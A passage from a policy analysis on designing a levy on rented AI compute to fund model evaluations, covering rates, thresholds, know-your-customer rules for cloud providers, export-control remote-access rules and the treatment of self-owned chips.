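| $20 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| $60 billion | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| $200 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |

On the middle estimate, the illustrative 0.5% rate would raise $300 million, three times the target. One country acting alone would have a smaller base, so 0.5% looks cautious but not absurd. At 0.17%, the customer with 10,000 H100s would owe about $238,000 a year on rent of $240 million.

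The yield would also be unstable. When spending falls, the threshold doesn't, so the levy falls by a larger percentage:

percentage change in levy = percentage change in spending × S ÷ (S − T)

For our customer, S ÷ (S − T) is 240 ÷ 140, or about 1.7. If its rent fell by a quarter, its levy would fall by 43%, from $700,000 to $400,000. Evaluators' salaries wouldn't fall with it, so a levy on money would need either a reserve fund or a rate that the government resets every year. A levy on TPP-hours would be steadier if prices fell, but not if customers rented fewer chips.

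### Long contracts

Customers can rent accelerators on demand, by the hour, or reserve them for up to five years, so rents for the same chip can be very different. In October 2025, contract prices for an H100 ranged from $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in SemiAnalysis's data. A developer that signed at $1.70 that month would pay $149 million a year for 10,000 of them and owe a levy of $245,000. A rival that signed a year later at $2.74 would owe $700,000 for the same number of chips. Long contracts are not always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price to secure future supply.

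This need not be unfair, since sales taxes also take less from a buyer who got a good deal. The timing of payments is a more serious problem, because customers with long contracts typically pay about 25% of the contract's value in advance. A customer that rents $90 million of compute a year for four years would pay $90 million up front and then $67.5 million each year. If the levy counted payments when they were made, the first year would come to $157.5 million and the customer would owe $287,500, although its use never reaches the threshold. The law should count spending in the year the provider makes the chips available, regardless of when the customer pays.

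Reserved chips that stand idle should count too. The levy is on having the capacity, and exempting idle chips would require somebody to check what every machine was doing. A customer with too many chips can sublet them, and the resale exemption would then cover the sublet hours. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes developers doing this in 2026.

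### Credits and bundles

Cloud companies often give AI developers credits, sometimes in return for shares, and the developers use the credits instead of cash to buy compute. Our customer might pay for its $240 million of compute with $80 million in cash and $160 million in credits, for which it has issued shares. If only cash counts, its spending is below the threshold and it owes nothing.

A levy on money spent should count credits exchanged for shares as payment. Shares in a private company may have no clear price, so it is easier to value the compute. Valuing it at the advertised price of $3.53 would raise the customer's levy from $700,000 to $1.05 million.

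An independent benchmark would help, but the index company CF Benchmarks writes that no single transparent reference price is widely established. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that Platts, S&P Global's commodity-price service, launched 16 daily prices on December 1. They cover four Nvidia chips, each rented either on demand or on terms that let the provider interrupt the job, and each priced both by the hour and by the million tokens of output. These prices would be useful for valuing an Nvidia chip, but they don't cover multi-year reservations or the chips that Google and Amazon design. For those, the tax authority would have to look at what unrelated customers pay.

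The provider could also shrink the taxable amount by shifting charges within a bundle. Cloud bills usually include storage, networking, software and support as well as accelerators. If the customer's full bill is $280 million, including $240 million for accelerators, the provider could rewrite it as $180 million for accelerators and $100 million for everything else. The customer would pay the same total, but the levy would fall from $700,000 to $400,000.

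Accounting standards already require a company to divide the price of a bundle in proportion to what each part would cost by itself, and the levy could use the same split. Some parts can't sensibly be separated, such as the ordinary processors and cables inside an accelerator server, and their price should count as part of the rent.

Such percentages can cause trouble if the law leaves them vague. A bill that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026 would withdraw a tax break from data centers used at least 20% for AI. Lautz and colleagues object that the bill doesn't explain how to determine the 20%.

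A levy on TPP-hours avoids almost all of these problems, because credits and bundles do not change how many chips a customer has or for how long. This is the best argument for such a levy, especially if cloud companies continue to invest in their own customers.

### AI services sold by the token

Many customers send text to a model that a cloud company runs for them and pay by the token instead of renting chips. Processing each token takes computing power, but the bill doesn't list accelerator-hours.

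A levy on the whole token bill would tax much more than compute. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running openly available models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, assuming the hardware is always fully used. If a customer buys 100 trillion output tokens a year at $1 per million, it pays $100 million, of which hardware accounts for $12 million to $35 million by Ornn's figures. The rest covers idle time, staff, the model itself and profit.

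A standard legal conversion from tokens to compute would be hard to set, because Ornn's estimate spans a nearly threefold range even under ideal conditions and the relation between token prices and chip rents keeps changing. Phillips describes token prices plunging in 2026, because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents rose, so a conversion based on January's prices would have been badly wrong by November.

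Counting the accelerators that run the service would be simpler than charging the token buyer. A company that sells tokens from rented chips would be the final user and pay the levy on its own rent, while one that owns its chips would fall under the rule for companies that run their own. Neither case requires converting tokens into chip-hours. Without such a rule, cloud companies would have a small incentive to sell tokens instead of chip time.

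### Thresholds that drift

A fixed dollar threshold exempts more computing when rental prices fall and less when they rise. In SemiAnalysis's composite index, renting an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. $100 million would have rented about 1,700 H100s for a year at the earlier price and about 4,100 at the later one. A dollar threshold set in 2023 would therefore have exempted more than twice as much computing by March 2026, even if Congress had not changed it.

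The amount of computing a fixed spending threshold allows can also shrink. At the spring price of $3.68 an hour, $100 million rents about 3,100 B200s for a year, but at $9.52 it rents only 1,200. In a shortage, higher prices could push hospitals and universities that were meant to be exempt above the threshold.

Price changes don't affect a threshold set in TPP-hours, but it will become outdated as chips improve and ordinary companies use amounts of processing power that only frontier developers use now. The government would have to raise the threshold every year or two, preferably by a published rule, since every revision is a chance to lobby.

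A combination may work best: processing power for the threshold and money for the rate. The law would exempt a fixed amount of TPP-hours and charge a percentage of the rent on the remainder:

L = r × S × max(0, 1 − T ÷ P)

Our customer uses 1,384 billion TPP-hours. With a threshold of 580 billion, 58% of its rent is taxable, and at a rate of 0.5% it again owes about $700,000. The provider still charges a simple percentage, and a sudden price rise no longer makes small users subject to the levy. But credits and bundles would still have to be valued, so a flat charge per TPP-hour is probably safer for rentals between a cloud company and a developer it partly owns.

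### Per year, per month or per cluster

An annual threshold favors short, intense projects. A developer that rents 50,000 H100s for one 30-day month at $2.74 per chip-hour spends $98.6 million. That could pay for a serious training run, but the developer would owe nothing under an annual threshold of $100 million. With a monthly threshold of one twelfth the size, about $8.3 million, the same developer would owe $452,000.

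The monthly version has the opposite bias, because customers can't carry unused allowance from a quiet month to a busy one. A university that does all its computing in one month may pay more than a company that spends the same amount evenly over the year. But the monthly version brings in money sooner. Under an annual threshold, our customer with 10,000 H100s would pay nothing until it reached the threshold at the start of June. Evaluators would receive most of their income in the second half of the year, unless customers paid in installments based on the previous year's bill.

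A per-cluster threshold measures how much processing power a customer has at one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. The US government adopted one for export controls in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for those controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading chip export limits by renting the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is needed for advanced chips going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

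Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. That is a low threshold for a levy on frontier developers, since our customer with 10,000 H100s has 158 million TPP. Over a full year, 12 million TPP amounts to 105 billion TPP-hours, less than a fifth of the 580 billion used as a threshold above. But the rule shows that regulators are willing to define a large customer by TPP.

The rule also shows that a per-cluster threshold is weakest when computing is spread across separate sites. The 12 million threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which the rule defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to assess whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves the affected customers. Developers facing a levy would get similar advice.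 A company running a popular chatbot from many unconnected sites could use an enormous amount of compute without having a large cluster. For a levy, total compute per year is the better main test, perhaps with a per-cluster test to catch short training runs.

Whichever period the law uses, the total has to cover every provider and every company under the same owner. If a developer spends $90 million with each of four clouds, it should owe $1.3 million on the combined $360 million.

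The developer has a single threshold but buys from four cloud providers, so one solution is for none of them to apply it. The tax authority would put the developer on its list of large customers, and each provider would charge 0.5% from the first dollar, for a total of $1.8 million. The developer would then claim the threshold once, on its annual return, and get $500,000 back.

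## Who the customer is: know-your-customer rules for compute

The tax authority can put a developer on its list of large customers only if it knows that accounts at several clouds belong to the same business. Companies rent compute under many names for ordinary reasons, such as having a subsidiary in each country or a joint venture with an investor. Some would also do it to stay under the threshold. The usual remedy is know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a seller to establish who its customer is and who controls that customer. Banks have followed such rules for decades, but for American cloud companies they have mostly remained proposals. The exceptions are some export rules, the newest of which took effect in November 2026.

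### Whose spending counts together

Suppose a developer spends $70 million a year on accelerators in its own name and $60 million through a subsidiary it owns outright. A joint venture in which the developer holds 40% spends another $50 million. If the threshold is $100 million, none of the three companies owes anything by itself. The amount the group owes depends on the ownership test.

| Ownership test | Spending counted | Levy at 0.5% |
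|---|---|---|
| Treat each company separately | $70, $60 and $50 million | $0 |
| Add companies more than half owned, in full | $130 million | $150,000 |
| Add every company in proportion to the stake | $150 million | $250,000 |
| Add companies at least 25% owned, in full | $180 million | $400,000 |

The 25% test comes from rules against money laundering, which define a beneficial owner as a person who holds at least a quarter of a company or has substantial control over it. The test helps police find the human being behind an account, but it doesn't suit a levy. A big developer may have no shareholder with 25%, and a joint venture with four equal owners would count toward all four owners' totals.

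Owning more than half is the safer test because only one owner can meet it. American tax law already treats businesses under more than 50% common ownership as one when it decides whether they are small enough for simpler accounting. A developer could avoid the test by holding 49% of a joint venture and controlling it by contract, so the law would need a backup. The simplest is to check who uses the chips. If the developer's engineers use most of the joint venture's compute, the venture's spending should count toward the developer's total.

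For years, the Commerce Department's export restrictions on a blacklisted company did not bind its subsidiaries, because the department treated them as legally distinct. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) recounts that listed companies could keep creating new affiliates, which the department had to add to the list one at a time. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Affiliates Rule*, exporters must trace indirect holdings and add together the stakes of all the listed owners, so if two listed companies own 30% and 25%, the total is 55%. A levy could also trace indirect holdings, but it could not combine different owners' stakes, because it has to assign the spending to one taxpayer.

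The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before the government suspended it for a year, until November 2026 (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*).

### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the customers of AI clouds. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the checks might work. At the time, Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap in export controls and give the government early warning of powerful new models, not to raise money.

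In their scheme, the provider uses the chip-hours on each customer's bill to keep a running count of the operations the chips could have performed. The threshold is the amount of computing used for the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider gets warnings when a customer reaches perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold.

Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of key staff and beneficial owners. It checks all this against government registers. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

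The provider reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as presence on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or an order for much more compute than a leading model would need. The provider keeps the records on everyone else.

Unlike know-your-customer rules, a levy would require the tax authority to know about every large customer, including those not suspected of wrongdoing. The authority would not need personal details such as a director's home address.

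Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because they thought most customers would use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. That was a reasonable guess for training in 2023, but they left the computing used to run finished models for later work. A levy on rent covers both training and running models. Many companies now run mid-sized AI services, so a levy would probably have more customers near the threshold than their scheme would have had.

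Egan and Heim also foresaw that developers would divide a large project among several cloud providers. They propose that the providers share information with each other, which raises an antitrust problem because the providers are competitors. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what providers may share, and a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A levy avoids the antitrust problem if each provider reports only to the tax authority.

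### From a hacking order to a stalled rule

The legal history begins in January 2021, when President Trump, on the last full day of his first term, ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who used American clouds to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform that many operations, or about 70 million chip-hours. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per chip-hour, this would cost about $190 million.

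The department published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024), on January 29, 2024. It would have required each American provider to write and follow a customer identification program, which the National Law Review compares to the information banks keep. The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, as McClafferty and Mince (2024) note in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. This matters for a levy because it is easiest to lose track of who the customer is when the service is sold through a reseller.

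President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order was not among those he revoked, so the basis for the identity checks remained. Nearly three years after proposing the rule, the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and a proposed rule is not legally binding.

Even a final version of the rule would have provided only half of what a levy needs. The 2021 order rests on emergency powers over foreign transactions, so its checks target foreigners. A provider would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign, but it could have stopped once an American developer had shown that it was American.

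Since then the government has put identity checks into its chip-export rules instead. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some advanced chips to be exported to China if, among other conditions, the buyer runs "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. In June the Commerce Department confirmed that its chip controls apply to Chinese companies wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners, regardless of where the customer is.

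### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These controls still did not cover renting computing power. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that supplying it through a cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which means the government takes comments after the rule is in force. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

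The rule targets data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The license requirement applies both to exporting the chips and to passing them on abroad. The rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, because the location of a customer's ultimate parent counts. It also covers indirect access, such as through a broker. The government decides applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

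Renting enough H100s to reach the threshold would cost about $18 million a year at October's price. With the newest chips it takes far fewer. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* gives the B300's speed as 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations a second, in 4-bit arithmetic. This makes its TPP 60,000, so 200 of them reach the threshold exactly. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and three racks are already too many. (Slower versions of the B300 allow about 220.)

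The exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In export law, that includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials may infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out, so an exporter can't rely on never having asked who the tenants are.

The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose a data center in Japan bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a Chinese game studio later asks to rent 800 of them. Those 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a license before it agrees, even though the original shipment was legal. The studio could rent 700 without one. If it then rented another 100 at a linked site, the operator would need a license, because linked sites count together. Morrison Foerster add that the rule still applies when the American chips are built into a foreign product, because it sets no minimum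 share of American content.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual for an export control, but useful to anyone designing a levy, because the Treasury, which contains the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has now helped write an ultimate-parent test for cloud customers.

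### From a license to a running total

A levy could borrow a good deal from this rule, but at every step something is missing.

1. **Identify the parent.** Overseas operators now have to find out who ultimately controls a customer. For the export rule, "nobody in China" is a sufficient answer. A levy needs the name of the parent and a number that every other cloud uses for the same company.
2. **Include customers at home.** The rule covers chips that leave the United States. A California developer that rents accelerators in Ohio triggers nothing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that even a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.
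3. **Measure use over time.** The export threshold is an amount of capacity, so an annual levy would also need each customer's hours.
4. **Report every large customer.** Under the export rule the government hears about a tenant when somebody applies for a license. Under a levy, it would need a monthly or quarterly figure for each large customer, whether or not anything is wrong.
5. **Add up the figures.** Nobody totals a company's computing across unconnected sites. A customer with 11 million TPP at each of 14 separate data centers would have about as much capacity as 10,000 H100s and stay under the export threshold at every one.

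Most of the new work is in the last two steps, and it depends on how large a customer has to be before a provider reports it. If the floor for reporting is a share *f* of the threshold *T*, a developer that spreads its rentals over *n* providers can hide up to

n × f × T

The lower of Egan and Heim's warning levels was 50%. With a floor at 50% of the $100 million threshold, a customer could split almost $200 million a year among four providers without reaching the floor at any of them. To close this gap, the floor must be no higher than the threshold divided by the number of providers. If 20 companies can supply accelerators in large numbers, the floor can be at most $5 million a year, the rent of about 200 H100s.

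A floor of $5 million a year would bring in many companies that will never owe the levy. On the earlier guess at the market, about $40 billion of yearly rentals falls below customers' thresholds, so at most 8,000 customers could be spending $5 million or more. The real number is probably far smaller, since a few giants account for much of that sum. If each check cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), checking 1,000 customers would cost $5 million, which is tolerable for a levy that raises $100 million. Checking 8,000 would cost $40 million, which is too much and would be a reason to set the floor higher and accept that some of the levy would go uncollected.

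### What happened at the banks

Bank-style checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces many of these rules, had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, more than twice what the levy is meant to raise.

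Monitoring compute customers should cost much less than monitoring bank customers. Banks have to watch hundreds of millions of accounts for illicit transactions that look like ordinary ones, while a levy concerns a few thousand business customers at most. Egan and Heim observe that orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay.

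From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, and banks largely ignored it. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports increased sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in itself, even when the money was legally obtained. A levy should include a similar offense from the start, since customers could try to avoid it in the same way, for example by renting eight lots of 900,000 accelerator-hours under eight names.

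Shell companies, which exist on paper and conceal their owners, have been harder to deal with. A bank can record whom a customer names as its owner, but often can't tell whether the customer is telling the truth. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register would help. From January 2024, companies in the United States were to tell the Treasury who controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider can't rely on the register to find out who controls a new Delaware company.

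Despite these failures, Congress is extending the banks' rules to new industries. The GENIUS Act, a law on digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against the dollar, classifies the tokens' issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their customers. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the bank regulators, would implement this requirement. Congress could extend the rules to compute providers just by defining them as financial institutions too. But that would also subject them to the rest of the banking rules, including the duty to report suspicious activity, which a levy doesn't need.

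### Privacy, secrets and small providers

The privacy complaint is strongest against the long version of the checks, which includes birth dates and home addresses. A levy needs only a company's legal name, tax number, parent and usage, and the provider never has to look at code or data. Foreign law is a more awkward problem. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that the European Union's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies from obtaining the ownership details that the Affiliates Rule requires. The European law protects people, not companies, so it usually allows a provider to collect the name of a corporate parent. In the remaining cases, the customer could file its ownership directly with the tax authority and give the provider only a reference number.

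Customers also have commercial secrets to protect. O'Melveny notes that companies often regard ownership information as proprietary. A developer's total compute is probably even more sensitive, because a jump from 10,000 chips to 50,000 suggests a new model is coming. The tax authority would therefore have to keep the totals confidential.

But the list of large customers reveals something about their spending with other providers. If the authority tells a provider to start charging a customer that spends $20 million with it, the provider learns that the customer spends more than $80 million elsewhere. The authority could prevent this by having providers charge everyone above the reporting floor and refunding those who turn out to be under the threshold. The $20 million customer would then pay $100,000 and wait for its refund. A frontier developer may accept this to keep its spending secret,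 but a hospital would reasonably object to lending the government money to protect another customer's plans. Publishing the list seems better, since no one would be surprised to see the largest developers on it.

For small providers, the worry is fixed costs. A neocloud with 30 employees can't afford a compliance department, and Parker Poe found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across the government's various lists. Under a levy, the authority would add up ownership, and the provider would only pass on a tax number and a usage figure. A provider with total rentals below the $5 million reporting floor can't have a customer above it, so the law can exempt that provider from reporting. A developer could exploit this by renting only from exempt providers, but it would need 48 of them to hide $240 million of rent. Splitting the work this way is impractical for training,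 which works best on one large connected cluster. A company that runs a finished model for millions of users could do it more easily, but it would have to manage 48 contracts.

### A new reason to hide

Charging customers according to who they are gives them a reason to be someone else. The size of that reason is easy to calculate. Each extra identity that the authority fails to connect with the others gets its own threshold, so it saves at most

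r × T = 0.5% × $100 million = $500,000 a year

The customer with 10,000 H100s and $240 million of rent could avoid its entire $700,000 levy by posing as three unrelated companies. But it would lose the discounts for a large order, and a discount of just 1% on its rent is worth $2.4 million. A developer that spends $10 billion would owe $49.5 million and would need 100 identities to pay nothing. The temptation to split is therefore much stronger for companies just above the threshold than for the largest developers. At a rate of 2%, the saving from splitting would be four times as large, which is one argument for keeping the rate low.

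Export controls give customers a far stronger motive to hide who they are than a levy would, and the results are discouraging. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would be about a million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips on to China. Customers who evade export controls to get chips will not be more truthful on a levy form.

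The levy could also weaken safety oversight. The list of companies that pay it would nearly match a list of frontier developers, and a government might want to use it to decide whose models to test. Being on the list could then subject a developer to testing as well as a levy of half a percent of its rent. Developers might respond as the bank customers did in 1985, and using the same records as a tax base would then make Egan and Heim's early warning less reliable. It would be safer to base any testing requirement on the model, so that a developer could not avoid testing by disguising who rented the chips.

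In other respects, a tax authority is better placed than an export agency to deal with hidden customers. According to WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025), an exporter that knows a foreign buyer has a blacklisted shareholder, but can't establish how large the stake is, must find out or apply for a license. The deal has to wait in the meantime, whereas a tax authority can let it go ahead and charge the customer as if the least favorable facts were true. American banks already do this when they withhold 24% of the interest they pay to certain customers who don't supply a taxpayer number. Under the levy, a customer that wouldn't name its parent would pay 0.5% from the first dollar, so most would find it cheaper to disclose the parent.

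A tax authority can also correct its mistakes. If an inspector discovers that three customers were really one, the government bills that customer for the unpaid levy, plus interest and a penalty. An export agency that discovers after a year that a shell company was renting compute for a Chinese laboratory is too late, because the laboratory has already trained its model.

The inspector also has better sources. The IRS can demand records from a company and from those it does business with, even when it doesn't know the taxpayers' names. In 2017 a federal court ordered the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to give the IRS records on about 14,000 customers whom the agency could not identify by itself.

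Income tax also discourages companies from hiding rent. A profitable American company saves 21 cents of federal tax for each dollar of rent it deducts. If it moves $100 million of rent into a shell company with no income, it saves at most $500,000 in levy and gives up a deduction worth $21 million. The developer could recover the deduction by having the shell bill it for "services", but that payment would appear in the developer's accounts, where an inspector could trace it. Loss-making developers have less reason to be deterred because they currently pay no income tax, though they would still give up deductions against future profits.

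Federal law makes tax returns confidential and punishes officials who leak them. This should reassure developers about their secrets, but it would also prevent the IRS from routinely sharing its list of large customers with export officials or evaluators. Congress could write an exception, but each agency it added would give some customers another reason to conceal who they are.

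## Companies that run their own chips

A levy on chip rentals does not apply to a company that runs its own chips. The customer that rents 10,000 H100s for $240 million a year owes $700,000 a year. A competitor that buys the same chips and runs them itself can train the same models but owes nothing. This is unfair to the renter and leaves less money for evaluators.

The exemption for self-supply also makes buying chips slightly more attractive than renting them. If R is the yearly rent, r the rate of the levy and C the yearly cost of owning and running the same chips, the levy changes a developer's decision only when

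R < C < R × (1 + r)

A 0.5% levy on rented computing would make owning chips cheaper than renting them only for developers who would otherwise pay less than 0.5% more to own, and there can't be many of them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

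The amounts in the next table are the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover everything a developer uses for research, training and running its models, converted into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Where it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
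| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Mostly Google's own; Google also rents from SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and leases chips directly |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX's own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the compute that these five developers use, so a levy on rentals would miss about half of it. These estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and products such as search.

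At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting DeepMind's chips would cost about $38 billion a year, and a 0.5% levy on that would be $190 million. This estimate is probably too high, since big customers pay less and newer chips cost less for the same processing power. But even at half the price, the uncollected levy would be $95 million, nearly the whole $100 million target.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a developer is renting chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips and sell access to their customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales as its own and pays the cloud company for the computing capacity, which looks like a rental. If the cloud company instead bore the cost of the chips and paid the developer a royalty, the arrangement would be self-supply, even though the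 chips and the work would be the same.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic owns very little of the enormous amount of compute it controls. In an amended securities filing on November 2, 2026, it disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and supporting infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

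If the whole $70.7 billion counted as rent, a 0.5% levy would cost Anthropic about $350 million in a year. At 0.14%, Anthropic alone would cover the $100 million target. It would be paying for tests of Google's models while Google paid almost nothing. (OpenAI has committed another $50 billion or so for 2026, so the guess of $100 billion for the whole rental market now looks low.)

Much of Anthropic's spending, however, is moving away from ordinary cloud rental. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new arrangement called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute. The rent over five years is $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. Other investors own only the buildings. In August, the investment firms Macquarie and GIC agreed to own and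 fund new American data centers that Anthropic will rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

If the levy covered only "cloud services", Anthropic could argue that leasing chips alone isn't a cloud service. If that argument succeeded, a 0.5% levy would raise $125 million a year less. The law should cover any payment for the use of accelerators, whether or not the recipient also runs them. This wording would exclude rent for an empty building.

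### Deemed receipts

Even a wider definition of rent doesn't cover Google's own chips. The most developed remedy is deemed receipts, a minimum based on cost, which the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff included in Senator Wyden's tax on data-center sales. Multinational companies already use a similar method to price services that one subsidiary provides to another.

The calculation starts with a portion of the cost of buildings and equipment. It adds yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and then a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry:

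D = (K ÷ n + E) × (1 + m)

K is the cost of the equipment, n the number of years over which the operator writes it off, E the yearly running costs and m the markup. The staff don't give values for n or m. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cluster, writes it off over five years, pays $0.5 billion a year to run it and must add a 15% markup. Then

D = ($2 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.15 = $2.875 billion

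Each year the operator pays tax on D or on its actual receipts, whichever is greater. If it rents the cluster to other companies for $4 billion, it pays tax on $4 billion. If it keeps the cluster for itself, it pays tax on D, which is $2.875 billion.

The minimum is only for large companies, and the staff offer two thresholds as examples. It would apply to every data center that an operator owns, leases or operates if the operator's data-center assets originally cost more than $25 billion. It would also apply to any data center that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The staff would apply the same rules when a large company avoids formal ownership but effectively controls a data center through loans, guarantees or other financial arrangements. For example, a hyperscaler might promise, before construction begins, to lease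 everything in a data center for many years.

A levy would need a much lower threshold than $25 billion. Assuming each B200 costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking, $24 billion buys 480,000 of them. That is nearly as much processing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A developer that owned those chips and sold nothing would escape both tests. It would be simpler to give owners the same allowance as renters and charge them on everything above it.

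The "greater of" test also has a gap. The $10 billion cluster would contain 200,000 B200s. If its owner rented out half of them at the spring price of $3.68 an hour, it would take in $3.2 billion. That is more than the $2.875 billion in deemed receipts for the whole cluster, so the owner would owe nothing extra for the half it kept for its own AI lab. A levy should charge rented chips on their rent and apply deemed receipts only to the rest. The levy would then apply to $3.2 billion plus half of $2.875 billion, or about $4.7 billion.

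### Buying chips to avoid the levy

Deemed receipts are worth the trouble only if the charge they protect is worth avoiding. For the $10 billion cluster, before any allowance, it comes to:

| Rate | Charge per year | Over five years | Same cost as extra interest of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.9 million | $14.4 million | 0.05 percentage points |
| 0.5% | $14.4 million | $71.9 million | 0.24 percentage points |
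| 2% | $57.5 million | $287.5 million | 0.96 percentage points |

The last column shows how much worse the developer's loan terms would have to be than a cloud company's to cancel out the saving from owning. It assumes that the owner borrows the $10 billion and repays a fifth each year, and so owes $6 billion on average.

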